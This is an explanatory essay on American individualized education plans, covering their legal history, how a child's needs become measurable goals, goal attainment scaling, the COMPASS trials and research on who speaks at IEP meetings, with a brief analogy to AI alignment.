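# Individualized education plans and the problem of setting goals for people who cannot fully state their own needs

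## What is an individualized education plan, and why was it built as a negotiation?

An individualized education program (IEP), often called an individualized education plan, is a written yearly plan for a disabled child at school. It sets out what the child can do now, what goals the child will work toward and what services the school will provide. American public schools must have one for every child who qualifies under the Individuals with Disabilities Education Act (IDEA), which Congress first passed in 1975. The child's parents write it with teachers and other school staff, and the child joins them when appropriate. Schools served 3.6 million children under the law in 1976, according to the U.S. Department of Education's *2025 Annual Report to Congress on the Individuals with Disabilities Education Act*. By 2024 the number was 8,194,424, according to The Advocacy Institute's *Number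 of IDEA-eligible Students Increases 3 Percent in 2024; Tops 8 Million*.

SH, a kindergartener in Campbell County, Wyoming, had such a plan in January 2016. The adults who wrote it recorded delays in her motor coordination and noted that she "needs maximal to moderate assistance to participate in all daily activities". She walked with a wide gait. They wrote that she needed an adult watching her throughout the school day to be safe. On January 13 she slipped on an icy playground and broke her femur. Her grandparents, who were her legal guardians, sued the school district. They argued that the plan was a contract and that the school had broken it by leaving her unsupervised.

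The Wyoming Supreme Court ruled against them in 2018. Its opinion, in FindLaw's *SH v. Campbell County School District*, quotes several passages from the plan, all adults' accounts of what SH could do and what she needed. These adults were proxies, meaning people who state another person's needs or wishes for them, such as parents, teachers, carers or guardians. Proxies wrote SH's plan and also went to court over its meaning after her fall.

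The grandparents had a practical reason to talk about contracts, because Wyoming law shields school districts from most injury claims but not from contract claims. The idea was also plausible, since it goes back to the people who designed the IEP.

### Exclusion, two lawsuits and a law

In the early 1970s, American schools could lawfully turn many disabled children away. In *The Special Education Bargain*, a legal history of the IEP, Hsin (2025) puts the number of school-aged children without any education at two million, including about a million disabled children whom the law had declared "uneducable". Other disabled children were admitted but put in separate classrooms, where they repeated the same chores until they dropped out.

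Pennsylvania allowed its schools to refuse any child who had not reached a mental age of five by the usual age for first grade. Thirteen children with intellectual disabilities challenged this in *PARC v. Pennsylvania* (PARC was the Pennsylvania Association for Retarded Children), and in 1972 the state settled. It agreed to educate every child with an intellectual disability up to the age of 21, and to fit the education to each child's capacities. EBSCO's *U.S. Law Provides for Public Education of Disabled Children* reports that many districts said they could not do this, but the settlement bound them anyway. A few months later, in *Mills v. Board of Education*, a federal court in Washington, D.C. applied the same idea in a constitutional ruling that covered all disabled children in the District. The court did not accept lack of money as an excuse.

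These victories changed less than one might expect. By 1973 forty-five states had some law requiring schools to educate disabled children. Some of those laws covered only children "who could benefit from education", which let schools exclude any child they had judged uneducable, and other states did not enforce their laws. A Senate report counted 1.75 million disabled children who received no educational services in 1974–75. Congress used a lower figure in its findings, one million children shut out of public school entirely, and added that more than half of the country's eight million disabled children lacked appropriate services. The figures do not agree, and districts presumably had little reason to count the children they turned away. Money was also a problem. The Congressional Research Service (1995) lists the court decisions and the inability of states and localities to pay among the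 main reasons supporters gave for a federal law.

By then many parents and advocates had stopped trusting the professionals. In 1973 a representative of PARC told a Senate subcommittee that educators were narrowing the word "appropriate", which families had won about a year earlier in the court order that settled the Pennsylvania case. If a district had a program that met the state's minimum standards for a class of children, educators called it the appropriate program, "whether the child fits into it or not".

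### The word that Congress left open

U.S. Congress' *Education for All Handicapped Children Act of 1975* (1975), also known as Public Law 94-142, entitles each disabled child to a "free appropriate public education", or appropriate education for short. The act's formal definition requires the services to be public and free of charge, to meet the state's standards, and to include "an appropriate preschool, elementary, or secondary school education". It also requires the school to provide them in line with the child's IEP.

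This definition gives a team little help in working out what it owes a child. One clause repeats the word it should explain, and another refers to a document that does not exist until people have met and written it. The plan must deliver an appropriate education, which in turn is whatever the plan contains. Two early commentators, Joseph Ballard and Jeffrey Zettel, accepted this circularity and wrote that what the parties agree on becomes the appropriate program for that particular child.

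Congress did this on purpose, and Hsin gives several reasons. Children's needs varied too much for a few lines of statute to cover. Education was traditionally a local matter, so a detailed federal standard would have been hard to pass. The bill was already in some danger. Education Week's *Databank* (1985) recalled ten years later that Congress had passed it overwhelmingly but under the threat of a veto. President Ford signed it but complained about its cost and its reach into local affairs. The most important reason for the problem of setting goals is that few people believed a definition would work, because the professionals who would apply it had already talked their way around the Pennsylvania settlement.

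So Congress looked for a procedure instead. The courts had already supplied one in the impartial hearing, where parents could make school officials defend a decision. But a hearing comes after the decision, when the child may already have lost a year. The Senate considered having every child's plan sent to Washington for review, an idea that later scholars called "monstrously impractical". In Wisconsin's model, a team of professionals drew up the program and only had to consult the parent. Congress went further, giving parents a right to take part in writing the plan and making the finished plan binding on the school. The Supreme Court has since read a minimum standard into the law, in *Rowley* and *Endrew F.*, but the content of each child's education is still decided at the meeting.

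### What the plan contains and who writes it

A plan begins with a referral, usually from a parent or teacher. *Individualized Education Plans* (Phillips, 2024) describes the usual next steps: the parent consents to an evaluation, specialists carry it out, and the school decides whether the child is eligible. The team must then meet within 30 days, and it reviews the plan at least once a year.

The required contents of a plan have grown since 1975. The right-hand column below follows the federal regulations as of August 2026, from *Individualized Education Programs* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its rules.

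| Part of the plan | 1975 Act | Regulations in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Present levels | Current educational performance | Current academic achievement and functional performance, and the effect of the disability on progress in the general curriculum |
| Goals | Annual goals, with short-term objectives for every child | Measurable annual goals, academic and functional; short-term objectives only for children who take alternate assessments |
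| Checking | Objective criteria and a schedule for judging, at least yearly, whether the child is achieving the objectives | The method for measuring progress and the dates of progress reports |
| Services | Specific educational services | Special education, related services and aids, with a basis in peer-reviewed research "to the extent practicable"; support for staff |
| Time with other children | Extent of participation in regular programs | An explanation of any time apart from nondisabled children |
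| Tests | No requirement | Accommodations in state and district tests, or the reasons for an alternate assessment |
| Timing | Start date and expected duration | Start date, frequency, location and duration |
| Adult life | No requirement | From age 16 at the latest, goals for life after school and services to reach them; a year before adulthood, a statement that the child knows which rights will pass to them |

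The alternate assessments mentioned in the row on goals are tests against different standards, meant for children with the most significant cognitive disabilities. These children are often the least able to say what they want. Their plans are the ones in which the team must still break each yearly goal into steps.

The IEP team must include the parents, a special education teacher, and a regular teacher if the child is or may be in a regular class. It must also include a district representative who knows what resources the district has. Someone must be able to explain what the evaluation results mean for teaching, and this can be one of the school's other members. The parents and the school can each bring other people who know the child. The child is listed last and is included "whenever appropriate".

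The rules protect the parents' role in the meeting more than the child's. The school must notify parents early enough for them to attend, agree with them on a time and place, arrange an interpreter if necessary, and try to include them by telephone if neither can come. It may meet without a parent only if it cannot persuade the parents to attend, and it must then keep a record of its attempts. The school must invite the child when the meeting will discuss life after school, and if the child doesn't attend, it must take other steps to make sure the team considers the child's preferences and interests. The rules on team membership place no similar duty on the school when the meeting is about a nine-year-old's reading.

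### A bargain that is not a contract

The Wyoming court told SH's grandparents that her IEP was not a contract. A contract requires consideration, which roughly means that each side must give something it did not already owe. The district already owed SH an appropriate education by law, so it gave nothing new when it wrote services into her plan. Most courts that have faced the question agree that an IEP is not a contract.

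The wording of the law supports them. Congress called the IEP a "written statement", not a contract, a bargain or an agreement. It could have required bargaining, as it had for employers and unions in the National Labor Relations Act. The Senate committee expressly said it did not intend to create a contractual relationship. The Council for Exceptional Children, a professional body that had pushed hard for the rights of disabled children, suggested at the time that Congress treat the plans as an informal mechanism. Today the Council's *Individualized Education Programs (IEPs)* describes the IEP as "a collaborative document".

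Still, people have continued to describe the plan as a contract. Massachusetts has told parents for more than twenty years that it should serve as one. Phillips calls it "a written legal agreement between all stakeholders". In October 1979, the federal bureau in charge of the law wrote that an IEP was neither a legal document nor a legal contract, but a few weeks later it wrote that an IEP was, in effect, an agreement.

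Hsin argues that people keep making this supposed mistake because Congress copied how contracts are made without adopting contract law, which Hsin calls a "process transplant". A legal transplant usually means that one legal system adopts another's rule, but here Congress adopted an arrangement of people and powers. In this arrangement, two parties who may hardly know each other meet to negotiate. The parents want the best education they can get, while the district has a budget to protect. Each side relies on its own information and can reject the other's proposals. Classical contract theory holds that a deal made this way is fair because each party is the best judge of its own needs. On Hsin's account, Congress likewise expected that if the IEP meeting had the right parties with the right powers, whatever they agreed on would be appropriate.

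There is good historical evidence that the IEP was meant to work like a contract. James Gallagher, a special education scholar, proposed a "special education contract" in 1972, with measurable objectives that parents could hold the school to. Alan Abeson and colleagues published a similar scheme in 1975 that closely resembles the eventual IEP. Someone who had worked on the bill later told the scholars David Neal and David Kirp that "while it's said not to be a contract, it is a contract for service". The Senate dropped a requirement to evaluate outcomes objectively because it feared this would make the plan a contract, but the House insisted on restoring it.

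Hsin also finds contract reasoning in the courts. Several federal appeals courts judge a school by its written plan and do not let it rely on services the plan left out, much as a court would hold a seller to a written offer. Another example is the case of A.D., a girl with a learning disability at a charter school in Washington, D.C. After two years she had met none of her goals, and a new evaluation found that she was still struggling with mathematics. Her team then wrote a plan with no mathematics goals and thirty minutes less writing instruction a week. Her parents moved her to a private school and won reimbursement. Hsin compares the ruling to decisions striking down grossly one-sided loans. I think this comparison is the weakest part of the argument, because a judge could have reached the same result without contract law, from the statute's requirement that services meet the child's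 "unique needs".

The thesis has other weaknesses. The statements about the drafters' intentions come from interviews that scholars held years after the law passed, whereas the Senate's denial dates from the time. Unlike a sale, a plan can be written without both sides' agreement. If parents and school disagree, the district has the final responsibility for writing it, as the federal agency confirmed in 1987, and the parents' recourse is a hearing. Hsin replies that parents can refuse services and can sometimes make the district pay for a private school. But Congress wrote the explicit consent rules into the law only later, so the 1975 bargain favored the school.

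These problems don't defeat Hsin's account, partly because Hsin claims only that an IEP could be a contract in law, not that it is one. The "written statement" view determines what a family can sue for, and SH's family could not sue for damages. Hsin's account better explains why the meeting feels like a negotiation, and why parents with lawyers and private evaluations tend to get more than parents who sign what the district gives them.

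A harder problem is that the classical case for trusting a bargain is that people know their own needs, but in an IEP meeting parents bargain over their child's needs. Hsin grants that parents are experts in their own children and mostly treats parent and child as one party. That is often adequate, but SH's grandparents could freely agree to a plan and still be wrong about what she needed, or never learn what she wanted. Gallagher wanted a lawyer or child advocate to join the parents and defend the child's interest, but Congress did not require one.

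### Whose wishes are hard to state

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what the people they serve want or need. It is difficult partly because nobody can write all of that down in advance, so a system may follow its instructions and still fail the person. Congress had a similar problem in 1975, because it could not spell out the right goal for each child and did not trust the people who would pursue it. Its answer was the individualized education plan (IEP), a procedure for settling goals one child at a time. Schools have now used that procedure for fifty years, producing many plans, disputes and studies. Some AI researchers already compare a machine's instructions to an incomplete contract, which makes the IEP's origins relevant to alignment. The comparison between IEPs and AI is still an inference, since Congress designed the IEP to control schools.

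How much the record helps also depends on the person. A four-year-old can make clear what she likes this morning, but she cannot tell anyone what she will need at ten, and her wishes will change as she grows, partly because of the plan itself. A sixteen-year-old who speaks fluently and has a learning disability can explain most of what he wants if someone asks him and tells him what is available.

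For a person with profound intellectual disability and no speech, the evidence of what they want is their behavior, such as reaching for something, turning away, or growing calm or distressed. Others have to interpret that behavior, with no earlier statement to check their interpretation against. An adult with dementia, by contrast, may have decades of choices and opinions on record, and these may conflict with what the person seems to want today. IDEA does not cover such an adult, because its coverage stops at 21.

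Most children with IEPs can express a good deal. This is a fairly safe inference from their diagnoses, though the federal categories do not measure how well a child communicates. In 2022–23, specific learning disabilities, such as dyslexia, accounted for 32 percent of the children served, according to the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES). Speech or language impairments accounted for another 19 percent, and many of those children talk, though with difficulty. Intellectual disability accounted for 6 percent and multiple disabilities for 2 percent or less. Disability Scoop's *Special Ed Enrollment Tops 8 Million Nationwide* (2026) gives similar figures for 2024, with learning disabilities at a third of school-age students in special education. Autism, at nearly 15 percent that year, is harder to place because it includes both fluent speakers and people who do not speak at all.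 Evidence about the average IEP therefore mainly concerns children who could have told the team something of what they wanted. There is much less evidence about those who depend on a proxy for nearly everything.

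## How does a child's need become a measurable goal?

Suppose the father of Leo, a nine-year-old autistic boy, says at an IEP meeting, "I want him to have friends." This is an ordinary wish. In *Informing Intervention*, Cox, Barrett and colleagues (2026) cite a survey of 551 caregivers of autistic students in which 81 percent said the child's plan had a goal for social skills, more than for any other area.

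The team cannot copy the father's sentence into the plan, because IDEA requires measurable annual goals. It has to find out why Leo has no friends, describe what he does now, choose something he will do by a certain date, decide what the school will provide, and check whether he has met the goal. The resulting goal is more precise than the father's wish but leaves out parts of it.

### From the father's wish to a written goal

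The evaluation should help the team find the reason. Leo may not know how to join a game, or he may find the playground too loud. An aide may stay so close to him that other children keep away. His classmates may be unkind. Or he may like being alone, in which case the wish is his father's, not his. Tests and questionnaires can show how Leo's social skills compare with those of other children his age. They are much less useful for finding out whether he is lonely or whether the others leave him out.

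The team then writes the present levels. For Leo, they might write that staff watched him at ten recesses, that he approached another child on his own once, and that he usually joined a game for about two minutes when an adult suggested it. *IEP quality in focus*, a review by the special education researchers Claude, Nagro and Brigham (2025), describes a 2006 case in which a federal court in West Virginia called the present levels "the foundation on which the IEP must be built". In 2010 a judge in Washington, D.C. said that nobody can assess a child's progress without them.

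Leo's team now has a starting point to compare with later observations, but it has described only Leo. Friendship also depends on the other children. The law encourages teams to leave them out, because goals must address needs that result from the child's disability, and a classmate's unkindness does not easily count as such a need.

The annual goal comes next. Texas requires four parts in every goal, which Texas Education Agency's *Goals and Objectives* lists as a timeframe, conditions, a behavior and a criterion. Leo's goal could look like this:

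| Part | Leo's goal |
|---|---|
| Timeframe | By June 5, |
| Conditions | at recess with his class, carrying a card that shows ways to join a game, |
| Behavior | Leo will ask a classmate to play, or ask to join a game, without a prompt from an adult, |
| Criterion | on 3 of 5 school days, three weeks in a row, according to the recess supervisor's tally. |

Each part of a measurable goal rules out a common kind of vagueness. The State of Oregon's *Measurable Annual Goals At-A-Glance* warns teams against criteria such as "successfully" and "as needed", and against dates such as "eventually" and "soon".

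A goal can have all four parts and still be impossible to measure. The Texas agency gives the example of a student who will ask for help "with 70% accuracy over 3 consecutive days". A teacher can count the requests, but it is unclear what would make a request inaccurate, and the teacher cannot tell how often the student needed help and did not ask. Two teachers watching the same student could therefore reach different conclusions. In the agency's rewritten version, the teacher creates situations where the student needs help, for instance by handing over an uncharged device or unclear directions. The student meets the goal by following the steps on a picture card and asking for help, without other prompts, in five trials in a row.

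After setting the goal, the team lists services. Leo might get a weekly half-hour lesson in a small group on how to join games, and an adult at recess who starts games that he likes. The school must then provide both, and Leo's father can hold it to that, although it cannot guarantee that Leo will make a friend.

The last step is measurement, which for Leo means a tally at recess. His teacher could also stage trials by asking a classmate to stand nearby with a ball, but a classmate who plays because a teacher asked is not what Leo's father had in mind. Even the recess tally can mislead, because it doesn't measure whether Leo has friends. He could meet his goal by asking every day though the others always say no, or miss it and still have a friend, perhaps a boy who sits with him at lunch and talks about trains.

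The goal is still worth having. If Leo never approaches anyone, his father should learn this from the progress reports during the year, and in Texas the team must then consider revising the plan.

### How good real goals are

Some real goals are no more precise than the father's sentence. Wrightslaw, a website on special education law, quotes the parent of a 15-year-old whose plan had only one goal, "Commitment to academic success". The parent suspected this was wrong but did not know what to propose instead.

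Cox and colleagues collected 530 social, emotional and behavioral goals from the plans of 153 autistic students in 28 schools in the Upper Midwest. They rated seven features of each goal as fully present, partly present or missing. About half of the goals (49.6 percent) described a behavior clearly enough for a stranger to recognize it. Nearly all the rest described one only loosely, as in "improve emotion regulation skills". Seventy percent of the goals gave a clear date, but only 45 percent gave clear conditions, and 26 percent clearly stated who the student would be with.

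The goals were weakest on the features needed to check them. Only 24 of the 530 goals, or 4.5 percent, gave both a level to reach and a way of measuring it. Twelve named the staff member who would judge the result. The figures on place are the most discouraging for a wish like Leo's father's. Thirty-eight goals named a specific place, but only one of them named lunch or recess, where children mostly make friends. Thirteen named rooms where staff teach children apart from their class.

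These ratings are strict. About 92 percent of the goals had either a level or a method of measurement, so a teacher who knew the child could often have filled in the other. Texas does not require a goal to state the place or the person who judges it, so a goal can satisfy the Texas rule and still score nothing for either. The researchers also saw only the goals, and some of the missing details may have been elsewhere in the plans. Still, a parent should be able to tell whether a goal has worked without relying on what the teacher meant, particularly if the teacher leaves.

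Earlier studies had similar results. Cox and colleagues describe a study of 39 autistic children aged three to nine in which about 40 percent of goals named a specific, measurable behavior and fewer than 10 percent had a numerical criterion. In another study, 40 percent of young autistic children had no social goal, and 30 percent of those who did not speak had no goal for another way of communicating.

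There is less research on present levels. Goalbook, a company that sells a goal-writing tool, reports on a 2025 University of Missouri study of 236 goals for 160 students. Plans that described present levels better tended to have better goals, with a correlation of 0.63 (1 would be a perfect match). This fits the courts' view that goals rest on present levels. But a careful teacher probably writes both well, so the correlation does not show that improving one would improve the other.

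Some teams also carry the same goals over from year to year. Endrew F., the autistic boy whose case reached the Supreme Court in 2017, had worked on one set of goals for several years without making progress. A copied goal can still be measurable, so the problem shows up only when someone compares plans from several years.

The evidence on whether better-written plans help children is mixed. Claude and colleagues compare two studies from 2013. In one, by Ruble and McGrew, plan quality accounted for 34.7 percent of the variation in children's progress toward their goals. In the other, by La Salle and colleagues, plan quality had little connection with scores on Indiana's state test. The studies measured both plan quality and outcomes differently, so they don't directly contradict each other. Unlike a state test score, a child's progress toward the goals depends on how someone wrote them.

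### Scoring goals that differ from child to child

If every child has different goals, it is hard to tell whether one child did better than another or whether a program works. Thomas Kiresuk and Robert Sherman had this problem at a public mental health center in Minneapolis in the 1960s. Their patients ranged in age from 16 to 80, and giving them all the same test meant scoring many of them on things that had nothing to do with their troubles. One objection they heard from clinicians was "I'm not trying to cure his Multiphasic!", a reference to the Minnesota Multiphasic, a standard personality test.

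In *Goal Attainment Scaling*, Kiresuk and Sherman (1968) set out a method of the same name for comparing treatments. Before treatment begins, someone writes a scale of possible outcomes for each of the patient's goals. The most likely outcome scores 0, the best +2 and the worst −2. The descriptions must be concrete enough that a person who has never met the patient can judge which one fits. Later, a follow-up worker who took no part in the treatment scores the outcome.

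Schools have since borrowed the method. For Leo's goal a scale might look like this:

| Score | Days a week on which Leo approaches a classmate without a prompt |
|---|---|
| −2 | 0 or 1 (where he is now) |
| −1 | 2 |
| 0 | 3 (the annual goal) |
| +1 | 4 |
| +2 | 5 |

Leo's scale starts from his present level, as scales in some school research do, whereas Kiresuk and Sherman used −2 for the worst outcome they thought likely. Starting from his present level makes progress easy to see, but his score cannot fall if he begins to avoid other children altogether.

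To combine several goals into one number, Kiresuk and Sherman used this formula:

T = 50 + 10 × Σ(wx) / √[(1 − r) × Σ(w²) + r × (Σw)²]

Here x is the score on each goal, and w is the goal's weight, or how much it matters compared with the others. For one patient, they gave "dependency on mother" a weight of 30 and a change in a personality test a weight of 10. The letter r is how closely scores on different goals tend to rise and fall together. They suggested assuming r is 0.3 in most cases.

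The formula standardizes the weighted sum of the goal scores. If the scales are realistic, scores on each goal should average 0 across many patients, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 1. The weighted sum then also averages 0, and the expression under the square root is its variance. Dividing by the square root therefore gives a standard deviation of about 1. Multiplying by 10 and adding 50 puts the result on a familiar scale, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10.

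Say Leo has three equally important goals and scores +1 for approaching classmates, 0 for asking for help and +1 for finishing his work. Each weight is 1, so the weighted scores add up to 2. The sum of the squared weights is 3, and the square of their sum is 9. With r at 0.3, the expression under the root is 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 9, which is 4.8, and its square root is about 2.19. Leo's score is 50 + 20 / 2.19, or about 59, which is nine-tenths of a standard deviation better than his team expected.

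The choice of r matters only moderately: Leo would score 61.5 with r at 0 and 56.7 with r at 1. The scales matter much more, because if the team had expected too little of him, he would get the same 59 for a worse year. For this reason the formula is safer for comparing groups than for judging one child, and Kiresuk and Sherman relied on assigning patients to treatments at random after someone had set each patient's goals.

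Critics have raised other problems. *Feasibility, reliability and validity of a modified approach to goal attainment scaling* lists the main ones from an earlier review: scoring is subjective, goals may be irrelevant or too easy, and the steps between levels may not be equal. Going from three days to four at recess may be much harder for Leo than going from two to three, but the formula counts both as one point.

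Who scores a goal also matters. An early test in mental health care, *On the validity of goal attainment scaling as an outcome measure*, found that therapists' ratings of whether clients had reached their goals poorly predicted every other outcome. The clients' own ratings matched most of the other outcome measures, though not how well the clients were coping in the community overall. This is worrying for schools, where the teacher who works on a goal usually also judges whether it has been met.

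### The COMPASS trials and the value of coaching

The best experiments on individual goals come from COMPASS, the Collaborative Model for Promoting Competence and Success, which Lisa Ruble and colleagues developed for autistic students. The child's parent and teacher each fill in a profile of the child's strengths and difficulties. They then meet with a trained consultant, and sometimes the child, and focus on where they disagree. Together they choose one communication goal, one social goal and one learning goal, and write a teaching plan for each. The consultant then coaches the teacher several times during the year, using goal attainment scaling to track the child's progress.

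Ruble's group ran three randomized trials of COMPASS in the United States. *Adaptation of COMPASS for use in Autism-Specific Schools in Australia* (Love, Cai and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the first trial, of 35 children, the COMPASS group made more progress on their goals than the others. A review of autism programs, *Early Intervention with Parents of Children with Autism Spectrum Disorders*, calls the same trial's results "not very strong" and finds no clinically significant difference between the groups. The second trial found that coaching by video worked as well as coaching in person. The third, in 2018, involved students about to leave school. According to Love and colleagues, 67 percent of the COMPASS group met their goals, compared with 18 percent of the others. The trial's abstract, reprinted in Behaviorist Book Club's *Service Delivery*, gives an effect of 2.1 standard deviations,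 well above the 0.8 that researchers commonly call large.

Love and colleagues then ran a trial without COMPASS's developers, with 36 students in autism-specific schools in New South Wales. They randomly assigned the schools' own consultants to learn COMPASS or carry on as usual. At midyear, after a period of pandemic home learning, the groups did not clearly differ. By the end of the year, 75 percent of the COMPASS students had met their goals, compared with 50 percent of the others, and the effect was 2.9 standard deviations.

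The size of that effect is open to doubt. The COMPASS teams wrote their own scales, while a researcher wrote the comparison group's scales from existing plans. An independent rater, who did not know which group each goal came from, judged the COMPASS goals to be of higher quality. The groups therefore differed in how progress was measured as well as in how they were taught. Thirteen students, all in the comparison group, had fewer than three goals and so no complete score, which left few complete scores in that group. The person who scored the final results also did not know which group each student was in, but relied on interviews with teachers, who did. An outside rating of autism practices, *Collaborative Model for Promoting Competence and Success (COMPASS)*, still describes the evidence as "emerging".

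Even if the gains are real, they could come from better goals or from the coaching. COMPASS also takes far more time. In Australia, it involved up to three hours of planning and four 90-minute coaching sessions, or about nine hours in all, while the comparison group had two half-hour meetings.

One study at least partly separates the two explanations. Ogle, Ruble and McGrew, in the *Proceedings of the 14th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*, describe 28 sets of teacher, parent and student who all had the same kind of goal-setting meeting. The researchers then randomly varied how much coaching the teachers received and whether it came in person or in writing. Students did better when their teachers had two or four rounds of coaching than when they had one or none. According to Love and colleagues' summary, one session or none made no significant difference to the students.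 Written feedback worked as well as in-person coaching.

This suggests that setting good goals is not enough. The study was small, with about seven children in each of its four conditions, and the pandemic disrupted its design. But the result fits another finding from the COMPASS research, that the program worked through the quality of teaching and students' engagement. Ruble and McGrew's 34.7 percent is evidence on the other side, but it comes from a group in which all 47 teachers and children had been assigned to COMPASS, according to Behaviorist Book Club's *School & Classroom*. It shows that children with better plans did better within the program, perhaps because better teachers wrote the better plans.

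None of these trials tested coaching with ordinary, vaguer goals, so the goals may have contributed something too. Coaching probably produces most of the gain, but it depends on a clear goal, because a coach who asks every eight weeks how Leo is doing at recess needs a goal clear enough to ask about. If so, the usual remedy for poor plans, training teachers to write better goals, will disappoint unless someone also helps them afterwards.

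### Does measuring a goal narrow it?

In a 1993 critique of the IEP, Goodman and Bond objected to requiring measurable goals at all. They argued that when a team must state in advance what a child will do and how someone will check it, the team tends to choose small, separate skills that are easy to test, and the teaching narrows to match. Leo's plan is open to this criticism because it is easier to count how often he approaches other children than to measure whether they like him.

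The goals that Cox and colleagues studied give the objection some support. Staff described the behavior clearly in 63 percent of goals about finishing tasks and 60 percent of goals about compliance, but in only 36 percent of goals about regulating emotions. It is easier to describe a child following instructions than a child feeling calm. The teams still set goals on the harder subjects, though they wrote them vaguely. More than half of the goals were about the social use of language and a fifth were about emotions, while only about 7 percent were about compliance.

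The same study found no goals for reducing self-injury or for communicating without speech, although autistic people and their families have named both as priorities. Other parts of the children's plans may cover some of this work. But difficulty of measurement doesn't explain the gap well, since self-injury is easier to count than most things a school tries to change.

Kiresuk and Sherman also worried that therapists would narrow treatment to the items on the scale, so they thought it best not to tell them which goals the committee had chosen. They believed that a patient who improved on one sensible set of goals would improve on another, and proposed checking this by having two people independently set goals for the same patient. Schools can't hide the goals from the child's teacher, who helps write them. They could have two people set goals separately, but that would mean doing the most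 laborious part of the plan twice.

Measurable goals matter mainly because they give families the power to challenge a school's account of a child's progress. If Leo's plan promised only to "improve social skills", the school could say every June that he was improving, and his father would have little evidence to dispute it. A.D.'s parents could point to her two years of unmet goals, and Endrew F.'s family could point to the goals he kept repeating. A family with no measurable goals would have to prove its case some other way, probably by paying for its own evaluation.

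But measurable goals can also protect a school that aims low. If Leo's goal were to approach a classmate once a week, he might reach it by October, and the school could report a success. Kiresuk and Sherman expected easy goals to be noticeable because every patient would reach them. That check works when someone reviews thousands of cases together, but it doesn't help a parent looking at one plan. Difficulty is also harder to judge than measurability. *An Intervention for Sensory Difficulties in Children with Autism* cites reliability figures from Ruble's group showing that raters agreed almost perfectly on whether a goal was measurable (0.98, where 1 is complete agreement) but less well on how difficult it was (0.77).

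On balance, the defenders of measurement have the better case, because a vague goal doesn't capture the wish either. "Improve social skills" is no closer to friendship than a count of approaches at recess, and it is much harder to hold anyone to. The objection is strongest when the count replaces the wish. Kiresuk and Sherman knew that staff might choose goals they knew they could achieve over what the patient wanted, and they suggested also recording the patient's own goals so that anyone could see the difference. For Leo, that would mean keeping his father's sentence in the file beside the recess tally and asking Leo in June whether he has a friend.

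## Who speaks at the meeting, and whose goals reach the page?

Leo's father got friendship into the plan by raising it at the meeting and persuading the team to write a goal about it. Researchers have mostly studied these two steps separately. Many have recorded who talks at IEP meetings, but fewer have checked whether what people say there ends up in the plan, which is the better test of whose goals a child works toward.

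### Who talks

In 1980, five years after the law passed, Goldstein, Strickland, Turnbull and Curry published early observations of meetings about children with mild learning problems who attended regular classes. Special education teachers talked the most, about twice as much as parents, who came second. No child attended. Martin, Huber Marshall and Sale (2004), in *A 3-Year Study of Middle, Junior High, and High School IEP Meetings*, take these results as a sign that parents had become active in planning.

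Other early results were less encouraging. *Special Education Teachers' Perceptions of Parent Participation at the IEP Conference* (Robinson, 1994) reviews several. In a study of 47 meetings, most of the parent behavior that observers recorded was passive, such as nodding. In another study, parents at a first IEP meeting mostly asked few questions and said little. Several groups of researchers, including Goldstein's, saw teachers arrive with a plan they had already written, so the parents could only comment on it. In meetings about speech therapy, the less the therapist said, the more everyone else said. The therapists may have been keeping others from speaking, or they may have said less when parents were talkative.

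In the 1990s Congress began requiring schools to invite older students to their own meetings. James Martin, a special education researcher at the University of Oklahoma, and his colleagues then observed 109 secondary-school meetings in one southwestern state and recorded every ten seconds who was talking. *Secondary Students' Involvement in Their IEP Meetings* (Martin, Greene and Borland, 2004) reports the main results. The full breakdown below comes from *Taking a Leadership Role in IEP Meetings*, a guide from the IRIS Center, a teacher-training center at Vanderbilt University. The last column converts the shares into minutes for a one-hour meeting.

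| Who was talking | Share of the meeting | Minutes in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Special education teachers | 51% | 31 |
| Family members | 15% | 9 |
| Administrators | 9% | 5 |
| General education teachers | 9% | 5 |
| Support staff | 6% | 4 |
| Students | 3% | 2 |
| Several people at once | 5% | 3 |
| Nobody | 2% | 1 |

The special education teachers talked more than three times as much as the families, a wider gap than in 1980. This isn't good evidence that parents' participation had declined, because the students were older and the schools were different. Some of the imbalance is reasonable, since someone has to explain the test results and go through a long form. It is harder to justify a teenager speaking for only two minutes in a meeting about their own future.

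School leaders in the same state had a more positive view. Of the 218 administrators who answered a survey, most described students as somewhat or moderately involved in their meetings, and over three quarters said teams almost always asked for the student's opinion. Nearly 60 percent also said team members had received little or no training in involving students.

The students' own reports understate the gap too. Martin, Huber Marshall and Sale surveyed 1,638 people after 393 meetings over three years, asking how much they had talked on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 4 ("a lot"). Students averaged 2.9, parents 3.2 and special education teachers 3.6, yet in the observed meetings teachers talked seventeen times as much as students. Asking people how much they took part is therefore a poor substitute for watching them.

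Surveys are more useful for finding out what students understood. Students scored lowest of all the groups on knowing why the meeting was held, knowing what to do there and understanding what people said. Students and parents differed most in how comfortable they felt saying what they thought (3.2 for students, 3.8 for parents). Some students may have felt less comfortable than they reported, because those who could not read the questions had another person from the meeting read them aloud and help mark the answers.

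Parents felt more comfortable speaking and said they understood more at meetings their child attended. This may partly reflect which families bring their children, because nobody assigned students to attend or stay away.

All of this evidence is more than twenty years old. The IRIS Center reprints the figures on how much each participant talked, with a note that most experts think little has changed, and newer studies mostly support that view. Doronkin, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Opening Oz's curtain*, analyzed middle and high school meetings for students with learning disabilities. The students were in the room, but the adults discussed them and made decisions as if the students were absent. One theme the researchers identified was "ignoring stated needs", so at least some students had spoken up without effect.

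*Unheard Voices* (2022), Sanderson and Goldman's national web survey of 1,183 parents, has the best recent figures on attendance. Only a third of the students had attended their latest meeting, and most of those who came did not take an active part. The IRIS Center's *Student Leadership in IEP Meetings* reports that about 30 percent of students in grades 6 to 8 attended, compared with 68 percent in grade 9 and above. Of those who attended, 57 percent stated goals for their future, 37 percent reviewed their progress on past goals and 28 percent closed the meeting. Neither of these newer studies reports students' share of the talking, so neither can update the older figure of 3 percent.

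### What reaches the plan

Taking an active part in a meeting does not guarantee influence over its decisions. For *Decision-Making in Special Education*, Richman (2015) observed four meetings over a school year, all run by one highly skilled teacher of middle school students with emotional and behavioral disabilities. The parents participated actively in much of each meeting, but the teacher kept most of the influence over decisions. Four meetings is a very small sample, but if parents had so little influence with a teacher this skilled, teachers' poor meeting skills are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

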